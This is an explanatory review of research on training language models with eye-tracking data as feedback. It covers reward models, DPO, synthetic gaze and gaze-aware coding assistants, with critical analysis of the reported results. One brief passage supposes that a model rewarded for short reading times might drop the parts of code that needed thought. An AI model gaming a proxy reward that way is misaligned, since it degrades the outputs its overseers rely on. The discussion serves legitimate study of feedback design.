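# Reading difficulty measured by eye tracking as a training signal for AI

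## What eye trackers record and how human feedback trains a model

Eye trackers record where a person is looking, many times a second. Psychologists use them to study reading because how long people look at each word depends partly on how hard the text is. Since 2024, several research groups have proposed using these recordings as feedback to train language models, the AI systems that write text and code.

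A programmer who has to approve code written by a model is called an overseer in AI safety, meaning a person who reads a model's output to judge, correct or approve it. Suppose she reads ten lines at an even pace, stays on line eleven for several seconds, goes on to line fifteen, returns to line eleven, and then approves the code. An ordinary feedback system would store only the approval. Under the proposal, a camera below the screen also records the pause and the return, and that record becomes part of the reward, the number the model is trained to increase. The hope is that the model learns something about line eleven that the approval alone could not teach it, but whether it learns the right thing depends on what a long look means.

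### The recording

Most current trackers work by video. *Introduction to Eye Tracking* (Kasneci, Maquiling and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual setup, in which an infrared lamp lights the eyes, a camera films them, and software finds the centre of the pupil and the reflections on the cornea. The software uses their relative positions to work out where on the screen the person is looking. Eyes differ in shape and size, so the tracker is first calibrated for each person. The person looks at a series of points at known positions, and the software fits its calculation to that person's eyes.

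The quality of eye-tracking data varies widely. *OneStop* (Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues, 2025) used a laboratory tracker that took 1,000 samples a second to record 360 native English speakers reading newspaper articles. The study used triple line spacing and interrupted the average session 6.7 times to recalibrate, which kept the average error to about seven tenths of the width of a letter. To collect data from ordinary users, *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used participants' own webcams and logged a gaze position about ten times a second. A pause of 200 milliseconds produces about 200 samples in the laboratory and two on the webcam. Two samples may show roughly which part of an answer somebody is reading, but they are hardly enough to time a pause on one variable name.

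Software then sorts the samples into fixations, the pauses during which a reader takes in text, and saccades, the fast jumps between them. *Tracking the Mind During Reading* (Kliegl, Nuthmann and Engbert, 2006) puts fixations at 150 to 300 ms and saccades at about 30 ms. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* (Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2025) warns that changing the detection software's settings can alter the number and length of fixations, so results from two laboratories are comparable only if both report their settings.

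Most saccades go forward. A saccade back to earlier text is a re-reading movement, which the literature calls a "regression" (not the statistical kind). *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* (2014) gives their share as 10 to 15% of eye movements in reading; in the recordings by Berzak and colleagues, it was 23% of the saccades that started from a word. Only some of them signal trouble with the meaning. Samuels, Rasinski and Hiebert distinguish jumps across several words, which readers make to understand the text, from movements of about a word or less, which correct where the eye landed. *Guiding the Gaze* (2025) treats even backward movements within a word as a sign of difficulty, so the short movements remain ambiguous. The programmer's return from line fifteen to line eleven is a long jump, so it is easier to interpret.

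Trackers also report the size of the pupil, which widens with mental effort, but also in the dark and with arousal or surprise. The tracker estimates pupil size from the eye image, for example by counting dark pixels, and Hooge and colleagues explain that a pupil of constant size looks smaller to the camera when the eye turns away from it. The recorded size could therefore change when someone reads to the far end of a long line of code, even if their effort stays the same. Researchers can correct for the angle or ask people to hold their eyes on one point during the measurement, but the second method doesn't suit reading, which requires the eyes to move.

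### Measures for a single word

Suppose a reader looks at one spot in a word for 210 ms, looks at another spot in the same word for 180 ms, moves on, and later returns to the word for 250 ms. The standard measures for that word are as follows.

| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | The first fixation on the word | 210 ms |
| First-pass reading time | All fixations before the eyes first leave the word | 390 ms |
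| Total reading time | All fixations, later returns included | 640 ms |
| Number of fixations | | 3 |

Many papers call first-pass reading time "gaze duration". *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) adds the share of words that readers skip, the share from which they jump back, and go-past time, which runs from the first entry into a word until the eyes move past it to the right. If the reader in the example left the word by jumping back, spent 300 ms on earlier text, returned for the 250 ms and then went on, the go-past time would be 390 + 300 + 250 = 940 ms. Go-past time counts the re-reading toward the word that triggered it, which makes the measure attractive for finding the source of a problem. *EyeLiveMetrics* (2026) describes software that computes such measures in real time for the words on a web page.

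In ordinary reading, Berzak and colleagues' participants averaged 194 ms for the first fixation, 215 ms for gaze duration and 307 ms for total reading time. These averages leave out the 36% of words that the readers never fixated. *Language Proficiency Assessment* instead counts a skipped word as zero, which would lower the 307 ms average to roughly 196 ms. This choice is easy to overlook, but it would considerably change the numbers given to a reward model, the program that turns human judgements into scores.

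### The eye-mind assumption

Inferring difficulty from looking time goes back to a theory of reading that Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter published in 1980. They assumed that readers try to interpret each word as soon as they meet it (the immediacy assumption) and that the eyes stay on a word for as long as the mind is working on it (the eye-mind assumption). If both hold, the time spent on a word measures the work it requires. A companion text, *Real Reading Behavior* by Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter, reports on 14 students who read 15 short passages from *Newsweek* and *Time*. The students glanced at some words very briefly and looked at others for one or two seconds. They spent more time on rarer and longer words, and on important parts of the text such as definitions. On this basis, the three researchers built a computer model of reading that finishes processing each word before moving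 to the next.

Just and Carpenter's variables accounted for 72% of the variation in looking time between words, but Kliegl, Olson and Davidson (1982) showed in *Regression analyses as a tool for studying reading processes* why this is weaker support than it sounds. Long words often get a second fixation merely because the first landed near one edge, where the letters at the other end are hard to see. Averaging looking times over readers, as Just and Carpenter did with fourteen, then inflates the effect of word length. In a simulation that scattered fixations half at random over a text, with no understanding involved, word length correlated with looking time at 0.47 when the average covered two simulated readers and at 0.77 when it covered eight.

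Kliegl, Nuthmann and Engbert later challenged the assumption that the length of a fixation reflects only the word being looked at. They had 222 people read 144 sentences each and found that it also depends on the words before and after. Readers are usually processing several words at once. When the next word was highly predictable, the current fixation was even longer, although easy text might be expected to shorten it. A training signal based on fixation length therefore locates a difficulty only to within a word or so. This hardly matters for finding a troublesome line of code, but it matters a good deal for assigning a reward to each word.

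*Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) summarises the usual finding that, on average, readers take longer and skip less when text is harder to process. But the effects per word are small. In the data of Berzak and colleagues, halving the probability that the language model GPT-2 gave to a word added about 7 ms to the total reading time, while one more letter added about 13 ms. Because word length affects reading time this strongly, researchers need careful controls before they treat reading time as a measure of comprehension difficulty, the effort a reader needs to understand a passage.

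Reading time also depends on the reader's purpose. Half of the participants in that study saw a question before each paragraph. They spent 23.1 minutes on the articles, against 28.9 minutes for the others, and answered more questions correctly (86.9% against 81.2%). An overseer looking for one kind of bug is in a similar position, so if she reads the rest of the file quickly, that is little evidence that the rest is clear. Fast reading also doesn't imply good understanding. Across participants, Berzak and colleagues found no significant relation between how fast people read and how well they answered.

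It is even unclear whether a longer look is a good sign or a bad one. Hooge and colleagues note that people look longer at things they like and also at things they find difficult. Chang and colleagues built their measures on the idea that users spend more time on an answer they like, but a researcher who studies readability would take the same extra time as a sign that the text is hard to read.

### From judgements to a trained model

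The standard way to train a model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) divides it into three steps: collect feedback, train a reward model on it, and use the reward model's scores to train the policy, the model that people will use.

The feedback usually consists of pairs. A person sees two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and picks one. The reward model gives each answer a score, r(A) and r(B), and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores into a probability that the person prefers A:

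P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the probability that a person prefers A is 0.73. Only the difference between the scores matters, so 102 and 101 would give the same result. If the person chose A, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is −log P(A over B), which is 0.31 here. If the person chose B, the loss would be 1.31, and training would raise r(B) and lower r(A). Over many thousands of pairs, the scores come to predict human choices with varying accuracy, and the reward model can then score answers that no person has seen.

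Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. It keeps the loss but replaces r(A) with

β × log(p(A) / p₀(A))

where p(A) is the probability that the policy gives to answer A, p₀(A) is the probability under a frozen copy of the policy from before the training, and β is a constant that sets how closely the policy has to stay to that copy. The loss falls as the policy makes the chosen answer more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than they were at the start.

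Gaze data can enter training at different points. A reward model can take the measures as input alongside the text and use them to predict which answer the person preferred. It may learn to count long fixations for an answer or against it. A designer could instead decide in advance that short fixations are good and reward them directly, which is a much bolder step. DPO has no reward model to take gaze data as input, so the data has to be used earlier, to decide which answer in a pair counts as better. Chang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on mouse and gaze data, used it to pick the better answers, and ran DPO on the resulting pairs.

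Their method needs people to read the new answers in every round of training, a drawback they acknowledge. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues avoid this by using synthetic gaze, meaning eye-movement measures that another model predicts from the text alone.

### Why researchers want feedback that nobody has to give

Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1 to 3% of users ever rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and earlier research suggests that asking more often annoys them. Paid raters are expensive and often disagree. Researchers are therefore interested in implicit feedback, which is information taken from what people do anyway. Search engines have learned from clicks for over twenty years. A chatbot's answer offers few links, and it is hard to know what a click on one means, but reading is the one thing nearly every user does with an answer.

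Word length, screen position and the reader's purpose all bias eye-tracking records, and none of them has much to do with the quality of the answer. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that eye tracking, unlike questionnaires, "does not suffer from human biases", although a reader cannot easily fake a fixation of 210 ms.

Optimising a measurable proxy can weaken or reverse its link to the goal behind it, which is known as the Goodhart effect. A model rewarded for short fixations might write clearer code, or it might leave out the part that needed thought.

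People who accept most of these facts still disagree about how to use gaze data. Some consider it noisy but usable and would include it among a reward model's inputs. Others are more cautious and would keep it out of the score, using it only to locate lines that give readers trouble so that a person can find out what is wrong with them. Critics expect that rewarding easy reading would damage the outputs. Experiments can address much of this disagreement. They can test whether fixations and pupil size really show where a programmer struggles, whether gaze adds anything to the text and to mouse movement, which is far cheaper to record, whether output that is easy to read is also good, and how much of the signal remains once a model trains on it.

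## The case for gaze as a training signal

Proponents of training on gaze argue that an ordinary rating contains little information. Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, point out that a preference pair records which of two texts is better but not by how much. Suppose a rater rejects one sentence because a plural "s" is missing and another because its words are in random order. Both rejections enter the DPO loss as the same label. Each label carries at most one bit of information, and because the rater gives it after reading, it doesn't show which word caused the problem.

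Raters can give more detailed judgements, such as a ranking of several answers or a number for how much better one answer is. Bondar and colleagues cite studies in which such judgements worked better than simple choices between two answers. But careful raters are expensive, and language models used in their place may disagree with people. Eye tracking is attractive because the person only has to read. Someone who reads a 300-word answer makes a few hundred fixations, each with a position and a duration.

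There is good evidence that those fixations reflect the quality of a text's grammar. In the experiments that Bondar and colleagues review, readers slowed down or jumped back at the word where a sentence went wrong. Errors of syntax, such as a verb that doesn't agree with its subject, lengthened the first fixation and triggered quick re-reading. Sentences with correct grammar but an odd meaning mainly affected later measures, such as go-past time and total reading time. Severe violations disrupted reading at once, while mild ones caused a smaller and later delay. A training algorithm could therefore use a recording of eye movements to locate an error and estimate how bad it is.

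Lopez-Cardona and colleagues go further and use gaze to predict which of two whole chatbot answers people prefer. They cite several studies that found strong correlations between human eye movements and the attention weights of transformers, the networks behind current language models. These weights set how much each word influences the processing of the others. The correlations make it plausible that a language model can use gaze data, but inferring preference from gaze is very different from detecting grammatical errors. In a grammar experiment a delay usually means an error, whereas in an answer about tax law it may mean that the reader has found the sentence they were looking for.

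### Building preference pairs

*The Pupil Becomes the Master* (Kiegeland, Reich and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to controlled sentiment generation, a standard test for DPO in which a model learns to write text with a given emotional tone. The usual version, described in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024), does not use gaze. Researchers first fine-tune the small language model GPT-2 Large on film reviews, then give it the opening words of a review and let it write continuations. A sentiment classifier scores each continuation. One classified as positive with a probability of 0.9 gets 1.9 points, and one classified as negative with a probability of 0.9 gets 0.1. The scores determine which text in each pair is chosen and which is rejected, and DPO trains the model on these pairs.

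Kiegeland and colleagues used eye-tracking data in making the pairs, so readers' behaviour helps determine which text DPO treats as better. They conclude that eye-tracking feedback "can be a valuable signal" for tuning language models. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues object that the method is tied to one task and one dataset, and that its criteria for ranking texts often leave much of the gaze data unused.

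A more basic difficulty is that a long fixation has no obvious sentiment. Readers may linger on "dazzling" and on "dreadful" alike. Gaze alone can therefore hardly separate positive reviews from negative ones, and when a method combines gaze with text, it is unclear how much of its accuracy comes from the text.

In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) answered that question for a related signal, the brain's electrical activity (EEG). They used existing recordings of 12 people reading roughly 400 sentences from film reviews. First they trained a decoder to score positive sentences above neutral and negative ones. The decoder was a version of Llama 3 8B that receives the text and 840 EEG measurements per word. They then used it to score sentences it had not seen in training, turned the scores into 3,640 preference pairs, and trained GPT-2 Large on those pairs with DPO.

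The decoder ordered 79.3% of the pairs correctly with the text alone and 82.9% with EEG added. When Harada and Oseki replaced the EEG measurements with random numbers, accuracy fell to 75.4%, so the improvement doesn't come merely from giving the network more inputs. Any claim about gaze needs the same kind of control. The result is less impressive as a model for effortless feedback, because the decoder needed labelled pairs for its own training and the participants were trying to work out the sentiment of each sentence as they read, which an ordinary user would not be doing.

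In a comparison on 506 pairs, DPO with EEG-based pairs made the model's reviews more positive, by roughly as much as human labels did. Pairs from a text-only decoder worked about as well. The EEG-based labels were 3.6 points more accurate, but this gave at most a slight advantage in what the model wrote.

### Predicted gaze inside a reward model

GazeReward, the framework of Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, adds synthetic gaze to an ordinary reward model in five steps:

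1. A prediction model, which other researchers designed and which stays fixed during reward training, reads the prompt and the answer and estimates eye-movement measures for each token (a word or part of a word). Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tried a small network that estimates only total reading time and a larger one, based on the language model RoBERTa, that estimates five measures.
2. Software transfers the estimates to the reward model's own tokens, because the two models split words differently. For "astrophotography", the small network gives three tokens the values 11.23, 11.49 and 10.16. The reward model has five tokens there, so each receives a fifth of the total, 6.58.
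3. A small trainable network converts the numbers for each token into a vector of the same length as the embeddings, the vectors by which the reward model represents text.
4. In the version called GazeConcat, the gaze vectors go in front of the text, between two special markers. In GazeAdd, each gaze vector is added to the embedding of its token.
5. The reward model turns this input into one score, and training adjusts it with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

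They trained reward models on two collections of human judgements. OASST1 contains conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. From each set of answers they took the two that differed most, which gave 6,567 training pairs. HelpSteer2 contains pairs of answers with ratings for helpfulness, and they trained on 5,938 of these pairs. They used a third collection, RewardBench, only to test the models trained on OASST1. The table gives the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred answer higher. The last column covers all the gaze versions they tried, six for each Llama model and three for Mistral.

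| Test | Starting model | Text only | With synthetic gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 68.9–70.2% |
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 68.3–71.5% |
| OASST1 | Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 67.6–71.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.7% | 58.5–62.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 57.9–62.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 56.0–58.7% |
| RewardBench | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 46.9% | 54.9–58.4% |
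| RewardBench | Llama 3 8B | 50.9% | 52.5–58.5% |
| RewardBench | Mistral 7B | 41.2% | 59.9–60.5% |

The best evidence for the method is that every version with gaze did better than the one without it. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tuned the settings of both GazeConcat and the text-only model, so they were not comparing a tuned model with an untuned one.

The size of the gains is much less certain. The paper reports improvements of "over 10%", but these are relative figures. The rise from 54.7% to 62.3% on HelpSteer2 is 7.6 percentage points, or about 28 of the test's 364 pairs. On OASST1, the rise from 65.9% to 70.2% is about 18 of 416 pairs. With a test of that size, a single model's accuracy has a standard error of about 2.3 points, which the spread over three training runs doesn't capture. The fifteen gaze versions on each test aren't independent evidence. Those built on the same starting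 model share one baseline, and all are tested on the same pairs, so a baseline that happened to do badly on those pairs would make every version compared with it look good. Quoting only the top of each range also means choosing the best of up to six attempts after seeing the test results.

RewardBench is much larger, with 2,985 prompts, but the baselines on it are poor. Guessing would score 50%, and the text-only Mistral model scored 41.2%. Reversing all its choices would have scored 58.8%, not far below the best result with gaze. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues attribute the poor baselines to small models and small training sets. Their gain of more than 40% for Mistral is calculated correctly, but it is the gain of a weak reward model over one that did worse than guessing.

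They also left training a policy with GazeReward to future work. A reward model that predicts a few more choices correctly doesn't necessarily lead to better answers, especially once a policy is trained to produce texts that score well.

### What synthetic gaze can add

The main objection to GazeReward is that its gaze data comes from the same text that the reward model already has. Call the text x, the preference of a reader y, and the synthetic gaze f(x). If H(y | x) stands for the uncertainty about the preference that remains once the text is known, then

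H(y | x, f(x)) = H(y | x)

Adding f(x) cannot reduce the uncertainty, because anyone who has x can compute f(x). The prediction model predicts the same reading time for "astrophotography" whether the user is an astronomer or has never seen the word. Random variation in the predictions would not help either, because it would be unrelated to the reader. The previous section's argument, that people's eye movements reveal what they leave out of a rating, therefore doesn't apply to synthetic gaze.

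Synthetic gaze may still be useful. The equation holds for an ideal reward model that extracts everything from the text, and a network trained on six thousand pairs is far from ideal. If synthetic gaze supplies a useful function of the text, the network may not have to learn that function from little data. AI feedback, in which a language model judges answers in place of people, is also computed from the text, and it can still improve a weaker model. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues describe their approach as inspired by AI feedback.

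Synthetic gaze could contribute a prior, a general expectation about which words take readers time. The prediction models learned it from eye-tracking datasets of 12 to 84 readers each. There is precedent for transferring such knowledge to a language model. In *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one directly on human reading data to make it a better model of cognition. But Lopez-Cardona and colleagues note that the datasets behind the prediction models were small and did not match their task. None of those datasets recorded people reading chatbot answers.

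Extra capacity might also explain the improvement, without any contribution from human reading. The network that converts the gaze measures has about half a million trainable parameters. GazeConcat lengthens the input, which gives the reward model more positions for computation. The larger of the two prediction models is built on RoBERTa, which learned a great deal about English before it was trained on eye movements, and some of that knowledge could reach the reward model through the predicted measures.

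A simple control would help separate these explanations by feeding the same architecture random numbers, or the predicted measures in shuffled order. If accuracy stayed at 70%, the result would not depend on human reading. Neither the GazeReward paper nor its appendices report such a control.

The closest substitutes come from other studies. In Harada and Oseki's experiment, random numbers made the decoder worse, which counts against the idea that any extra input helps. This is a lenient test, though, because noise can make a model worse than one with no extra input, and the EEG came from real readers. Khurana, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Human Gaze Feedback for Improved NLP Performance*, ran the comparison with synthetic gaze, but for classifying the sentiment of sentences rather than for reward models. Accuracy was 80.9% without gaze, 80.6% with random sequences of fixations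 and 81.4% with sequences from a trained generator. This suggests that synthetic gaze can carry useful information, but the benefit is only half a percentage point. Adjusting the generator to the classification task raised accuracy to 82.7%, but the generator was then learning what helps a classifier, and its output may no longer have had much to do with how people read.

Even a real prior from reading data might be redundant, because language models already compute one of the best predictors of reading ease. This is surprisal, which measures how improbable a word is in its context:

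surprisal = −log₂ p(word | preceding text)

A word's surprisal rises as its probability falls, from 1 bit at a probability of 1/2 to 4 bits at 1/16. In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein and colleagues compared ways of predicting how easily people read a text. Average word length, word frequency and especially surprisal tended to do better than established readability formulas, and all three can be computed without an eye tracker. A reward model starts as a network trained to predict the next word, so it already contains the information behind surprisal, although it no longer outputs word probabilities and may not use that information well.

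A stricter control than random numbers would therefore be to replace the predicted reading times with surprisal, word length and word frequency. If the reward model did equally well with these, GazeReward would just be an indirect way of marking long, rare and unexpected words, which might be useful but wouldn't justify recording eye movements. If the model did better with predicted gaze, proponents would have a much stronger case than they have now.

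A general prior might be enough for one use of synthetic gaze, which is distributing a reward model's score over the tokens of an answer. The reward model scores only whole answers, so the training algorithm has to work out which of several hundred tokens deserve the credit. Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025) used predicted gaze for this in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*. The method needs a reasonable guess about which words matter, which readers' attention may provide, but no new information about which answer is better. Galliamov et al. also tested a reward model that takes predicted gaze as input, much as GazeReward does.

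Unlike Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, Galliamov and colleagues trained a policy. They started from a version of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters and used HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Training with gaze converged faster than training without it and reached the same or slightly better performance, so they emphasise the reduction in computation. Proponents can fairly cite this as a practical success, but it gives little support to the hope that a model can learn something about its readers from gaze that it could not have learned otherwise.

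### Recorded gaze in the DPO loss

The information argument does not apply to recordings of real people, because their eye movements can depend on things the text doesn't determine. Two datasets, OASST-ETC and IFLLM, contain recordings of people reading AI answers. Bondar and colleagues instead recorded people reading single sentences and chose the simpler task of teaching a language model to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

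Bondar and colleagues used data from 42 people who read English sentences from a standard collection. The sentences came in 153 pairs, each with a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical counterpart, and each person read only one sentence from a pair. They kept the 38 readers for whom the tracker was well calibrated. They summarised each reading of a sentence as a list of numbers, the gaze vector, which includes measures such as the number of fixations and the average first-pass reading time. They chose the measures that best predicted whether a sentence was grammatical.

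Training then adds a term to the DPO loss:

loss = DPO loss + α × cos(h₁, h₀) × ‖g₁ − g₀‖

Here h₁ and h₀ are the model's internal representations of the grammatical and the ungrammatical sentence, averaged over each sentence's tokens. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The vectors g₁ and g₀ come from one reader of each sentence, and ‖g₁ − g₀‖ is the distance between them. The constant α was 0.05 or 0.1.

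Suppose α is 0.1 and the cosine is 0.8. If the two readers' eye movements differ by a distance of 5, the term adds 0.40 to the loss, and if they differ by 2, it adds 0.16. Training can reduce the term only by making the representations less similar, and the same drop in similarity lowers the loss more when the gaze vectors are far apart. The model therefore learns to separate two sentences more strongly when people read them very differently.

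Bondar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral and tested it without gaze data on new sentences, both in-domain and out-of-domain. The out-of-domain sentences differ more from the training data.

| Training | In-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Mistral) | 76.6% | 72.9% |
| DPO on text only | 72.6% | 67.2% |
| DPO with the cosine but no gaze | 76.2% | 73.7% |
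| DPO with gaze, all measures | 80.2% | 79.3% |
| DPO with gaze, all measures, averaged over readers | 79.8% | 78.2% |
| DPO with gaze, counts only | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| DPO with gaze, counts only, averaged over readers | 76.2% | 73.1% |

The gain over DPO on text alone is large, 7.6 points in-domain and 12.1 out-of-domain, but much of it only makes up for the way training on the 153 pairs without gaze made Mistral worse than before. Bondar and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted the small dataset. It was also trained to pick the correct sentence out of two but tested on judging one sentence at a time. Compared with the original Mistral, the improvement is 3.6 points in-domain and 6.5 out-of-domain, which is still respectable for 153 pairs.

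Around half of the gain over text-only DPO appears when the loss contains only the cosine and no gaze data, so separating the representations of good and bad sentences is evidently useful in itself. Gaze accounts for at most the remaining 3.9 points in-domain and 5.6 out-of-domain. Even this is uncertain, because removing the distance also changes the strength of the term. If typical distances are around 5, removing them weakens the term as much as dividing α by 5. A better control, which Bondar and colleagues did not run, would randomly reassign the distances among sentence pairs. This would keep the average strength the same and remove only the connection between a pair and its readers.

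The distance between two people's gaze vectors reflects the sentences they read, but also differences in how fast they read. Averaging over readers removes most of these personal differences, so if the benefit came from how hard the sentences are, averaging should preserve or even increase it. With all measures, most of the benefit survived. With counts alone, it vanished, and the model did no better than with the cosine by itself. One possible explanation is that individuals differ from each other more than averages do, so training without averaging pushes the representations apart more strongly. The version without averaging also had twenty combinations of readers to train on for each sentence pair.

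Synthetic gaze made no noticeable difference. Bondar and colleagues generated artificial sequences of fixations for 30 further sentence pairs and added them to the version with averaged counts. Accuracy stayed at 76.2% in-domain and rose from 73.1% to 73.5% out-of-domain. This is consistent with the information argument, but 30 pairs are too few for a serious test, and the generator produced no fixation durations.

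The method also uses far less of the information in the recordings than the original argument suggested. A distance is always positive, so it doesn't show which of the two sentences gave readers trouble, and the label still has to supply that. For each pair, Bondar and colleagues sampled twenty combinations of readers, but all twenty distances multiply the same cosine and act much like their average. The eye movements of 38 people therefore supply roughly one number per sentence pair, a weight for how much the difference matters. This weight answers the complaint that binary labels treat all errors alike, but it doesn't show where in the sentence the error is, because the gaze vectors summarise whole sentences. Bondar and colleagues propose using measures for single words next, because these could show the model where the error is.

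## The case for using gaze to find trouble, not to score outputs

A recording that shows where a reader had trouble can be useful even if it isn't used in a loss function. When the programmer keeps going back to line eleven, software could explain the line to her, suggest a clearer version, or ask a colleague to check it. If she is rating outputs, it could flag a rating she seems unsure about. On this view, developers should use gaze to decide when to offer help, and should not reward a model for changing how people's eyes move.

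A system that uses gaze to find trouble can rely on much weaker evidence than one that uses it to score outputs, because its mistakes do less harm. Suppose the programmer stared at line eleven because it contained a neat trick she wanted to remember. A help system that mistakes this for confusion offers an explanation she doesn't need, and she dismisses it. A reward model that makes the same mistake lowers the line's score, and if many readers stare at such lines, the trained model stops writing them for everyone. The drawback of using gaze only to find trouble is that the model itself learns nothing, and every reader who wants the help needs an eye tracker.

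Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) come closest to stating this view outright in *From Gaze to Guidance*. They write that the same eye movements may reflect confusion, checking, curiosity, familiarity or planning, so gaze is only "probabilistic evidence" of what somebody needs. Their assistant hedges its guesses and checks with the reader before explaining anything. Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to programming tools in *GAZEAIDE*. Their webcam software attaches recently viewed code to a question, but the developer edits the question and decides whether to send it. They stress that time spent on a line estimates exposure, not understanding, and they have not yet run a study with participants. Both papers are about assistants, and the rule against using gaze as a reward is an inference from their reasoning. Most other researchers whose systems fit this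 view don't argue for it.

Danry and colleagues tested their assistant on 36 people who read short passages while wearing camera glasses. Every half second, GPT-4.1 received an image with a red dot where the person was looking. After the passage, the model predicted from these images what had caused difficulty, and a voice assistant offered help. Participants remembered more and needed fewer words to get help than with an assistant that based its predictions on the text alone. The comparison is fair because the text-only assistant used the same kind of analysis. But two images a second miss many fixations, so the system is better suited to finding difficult sentences than difficult words.

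### A long look with an unclear cause

*Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which simpler text would probably not have helped. Participants read news articles of 250 to 300 words with no label, a one-line label disclosing the use of AI, or a detailed disclosure. Total fixation time averaged 58.7 seconds per article with the one-line label and 49.5 seconds with the detailed disclosure, although the detailed disclosure was longer. Pupil size hardly changed. Prajod and colleagues think the one-line label left readers with an unanswered question, and they suggest interfaces that offer more detail when a reader's gaze indicates that they need it.

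Articles without a label took 53.5 seconds. A reward for short fixation times would therefore favour dropping the one-line label, which would make the article easier to read but leave readers less informed.

This explanation is uncertain, though, because different people saw the short and the detailed labels, and about 15 people in each group had usable recordings. The 53.5 seconds seems to be the average for both groups together before they saw any label, and it is almost exactly halfway between the two later averages. The numbers would look much the same if the labels had no effect and one group read more slowly. A help system could also misjudge why someone reads slowly, but asking the reader would usually correct the mistake.

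### GazeCopilot

*GazeCopilot* (Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis, 2025) adds a description of the reader to the prompt of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. While a developer reads a piece of code, an eye tracker below the screen records four measures, and the software compares each measure's average with a threshold.

| Measure | Threshold | What the prompt infers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fixation duration | 241.31 ms | Deep processing, perhaps of complex or ambiguous code |
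| Fixations per second | 2.89 | Inefficient scanning |
| Mean saccade length | 132.74 pixels | Short jumps, typical of novices who read line by line |
| Pupil dilation relative to a baseline | 0.1 mm | High mental effort |

If, for example, fixation duration and pupil dilation exceed their thresholds, the prompt states that the developer showed long fixations and increased pupil dilation, adds the interpretation of each, and ends with "Improve the code." The prompt describes the measurements in words because Copilot could not interpret the raw numbers in pilot tests.

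The thresholds are averages that an earlier study reported for novices reading well-structured code. If values spread evenly around the average, about half of such novices would exceed any one threshold while reading good code. The pupil baseline comes from the first 60 ms of the session, which is about four samples on this tracker. The software records the line and column of every gaze point but then averages over the whole snippet, so the prompt doesn't include where the reader had trouble. It contains only four yes-or-no answers, which allow sixteen possible descriptions.

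Twenty-five developers each read three messy Java snippets, one per condition, in rotating order. They answered two comprehension questions about each snippet before and after Copilot rewrote it. In one condition, they wrote their own prompts. In another, Copilot received a fixed prompt stating that all four measures had exceeded their thresholds, regardless of the developer's gaze. In the third, the prompt depended on the developer's gaze.

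| Prompt | Mean gain in comprehension (scores from 0 to 2) | Developers who went from 0 to 2 | Mean readability rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own | 0.56 | 3 | 2.60 |
| Fixed gaze description | 1.32 | 11 | 1.96 |
| Real gaze | 1.44 | 15 | 1.44 |

Real gaze did best on every measure, but most of the improvement came from the fixed prompt. It raised the gain by 0.76 over the developers' own prompts, which two experts had rated mediocre, and real gaze added another 0.12. Across 25 developers, that extra 0.12 amounts to three more correct points in total. Real and fixed gaze did not differ significantly in readability rank.

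Elfares and colleagues report significantly higher comprehension scores after the rewrite with real gaze than with the fixed prompt (p = 0.014). This is hard to reconcile with the gains. The gap in gains between the fixed prompt and the developers' own prompts is six times as large, yet the same analysis found no significant difference between those two. The researchers say real gaze does better because it spares code the developer already understands, but the prompt doesn't identify that code. Perhaps a shorter list of complaints produces a better rewrite. Giving each developer a prompt based on somebody else's gaze would test this.

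### Timing help during debugging

Golrang and Sharma (2026), in *RTMS*, used gaze to choose which hints to show students as they debugged code. They gave 120 computer science students 25 minutes to debug a Python program with five planted bugs. Eye-tracking glasses measured fluctuations in pupil size, and a wristband measured heart rate. When a signal rose more than two standard deviations above the student's own resting level, a pop-up offered help and then showed a hint for the code the student was looking at.

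The 30 students in the control group fixed 0.90 bugs on average. Students whose hints depended on heart rate fixed 2.93, those whose hints depended on the pupil fixed 3.93, and those whose hints depended on either signal fixed 4.33.

Most of this only shows that hints about bugs help people find bugs, because the control group got none. The group with both signals also received more hints than the others. The pupil and heart-rate groups are more informative to compare because they received about the same number of hints in the same format. The pupil group fixed one more bug, so timing probably matters. Golrang and Sharma point out that the pupil reacts within about 200 ms, while heart signals can take seconds to minutes, by which time a student may be looking at other code.

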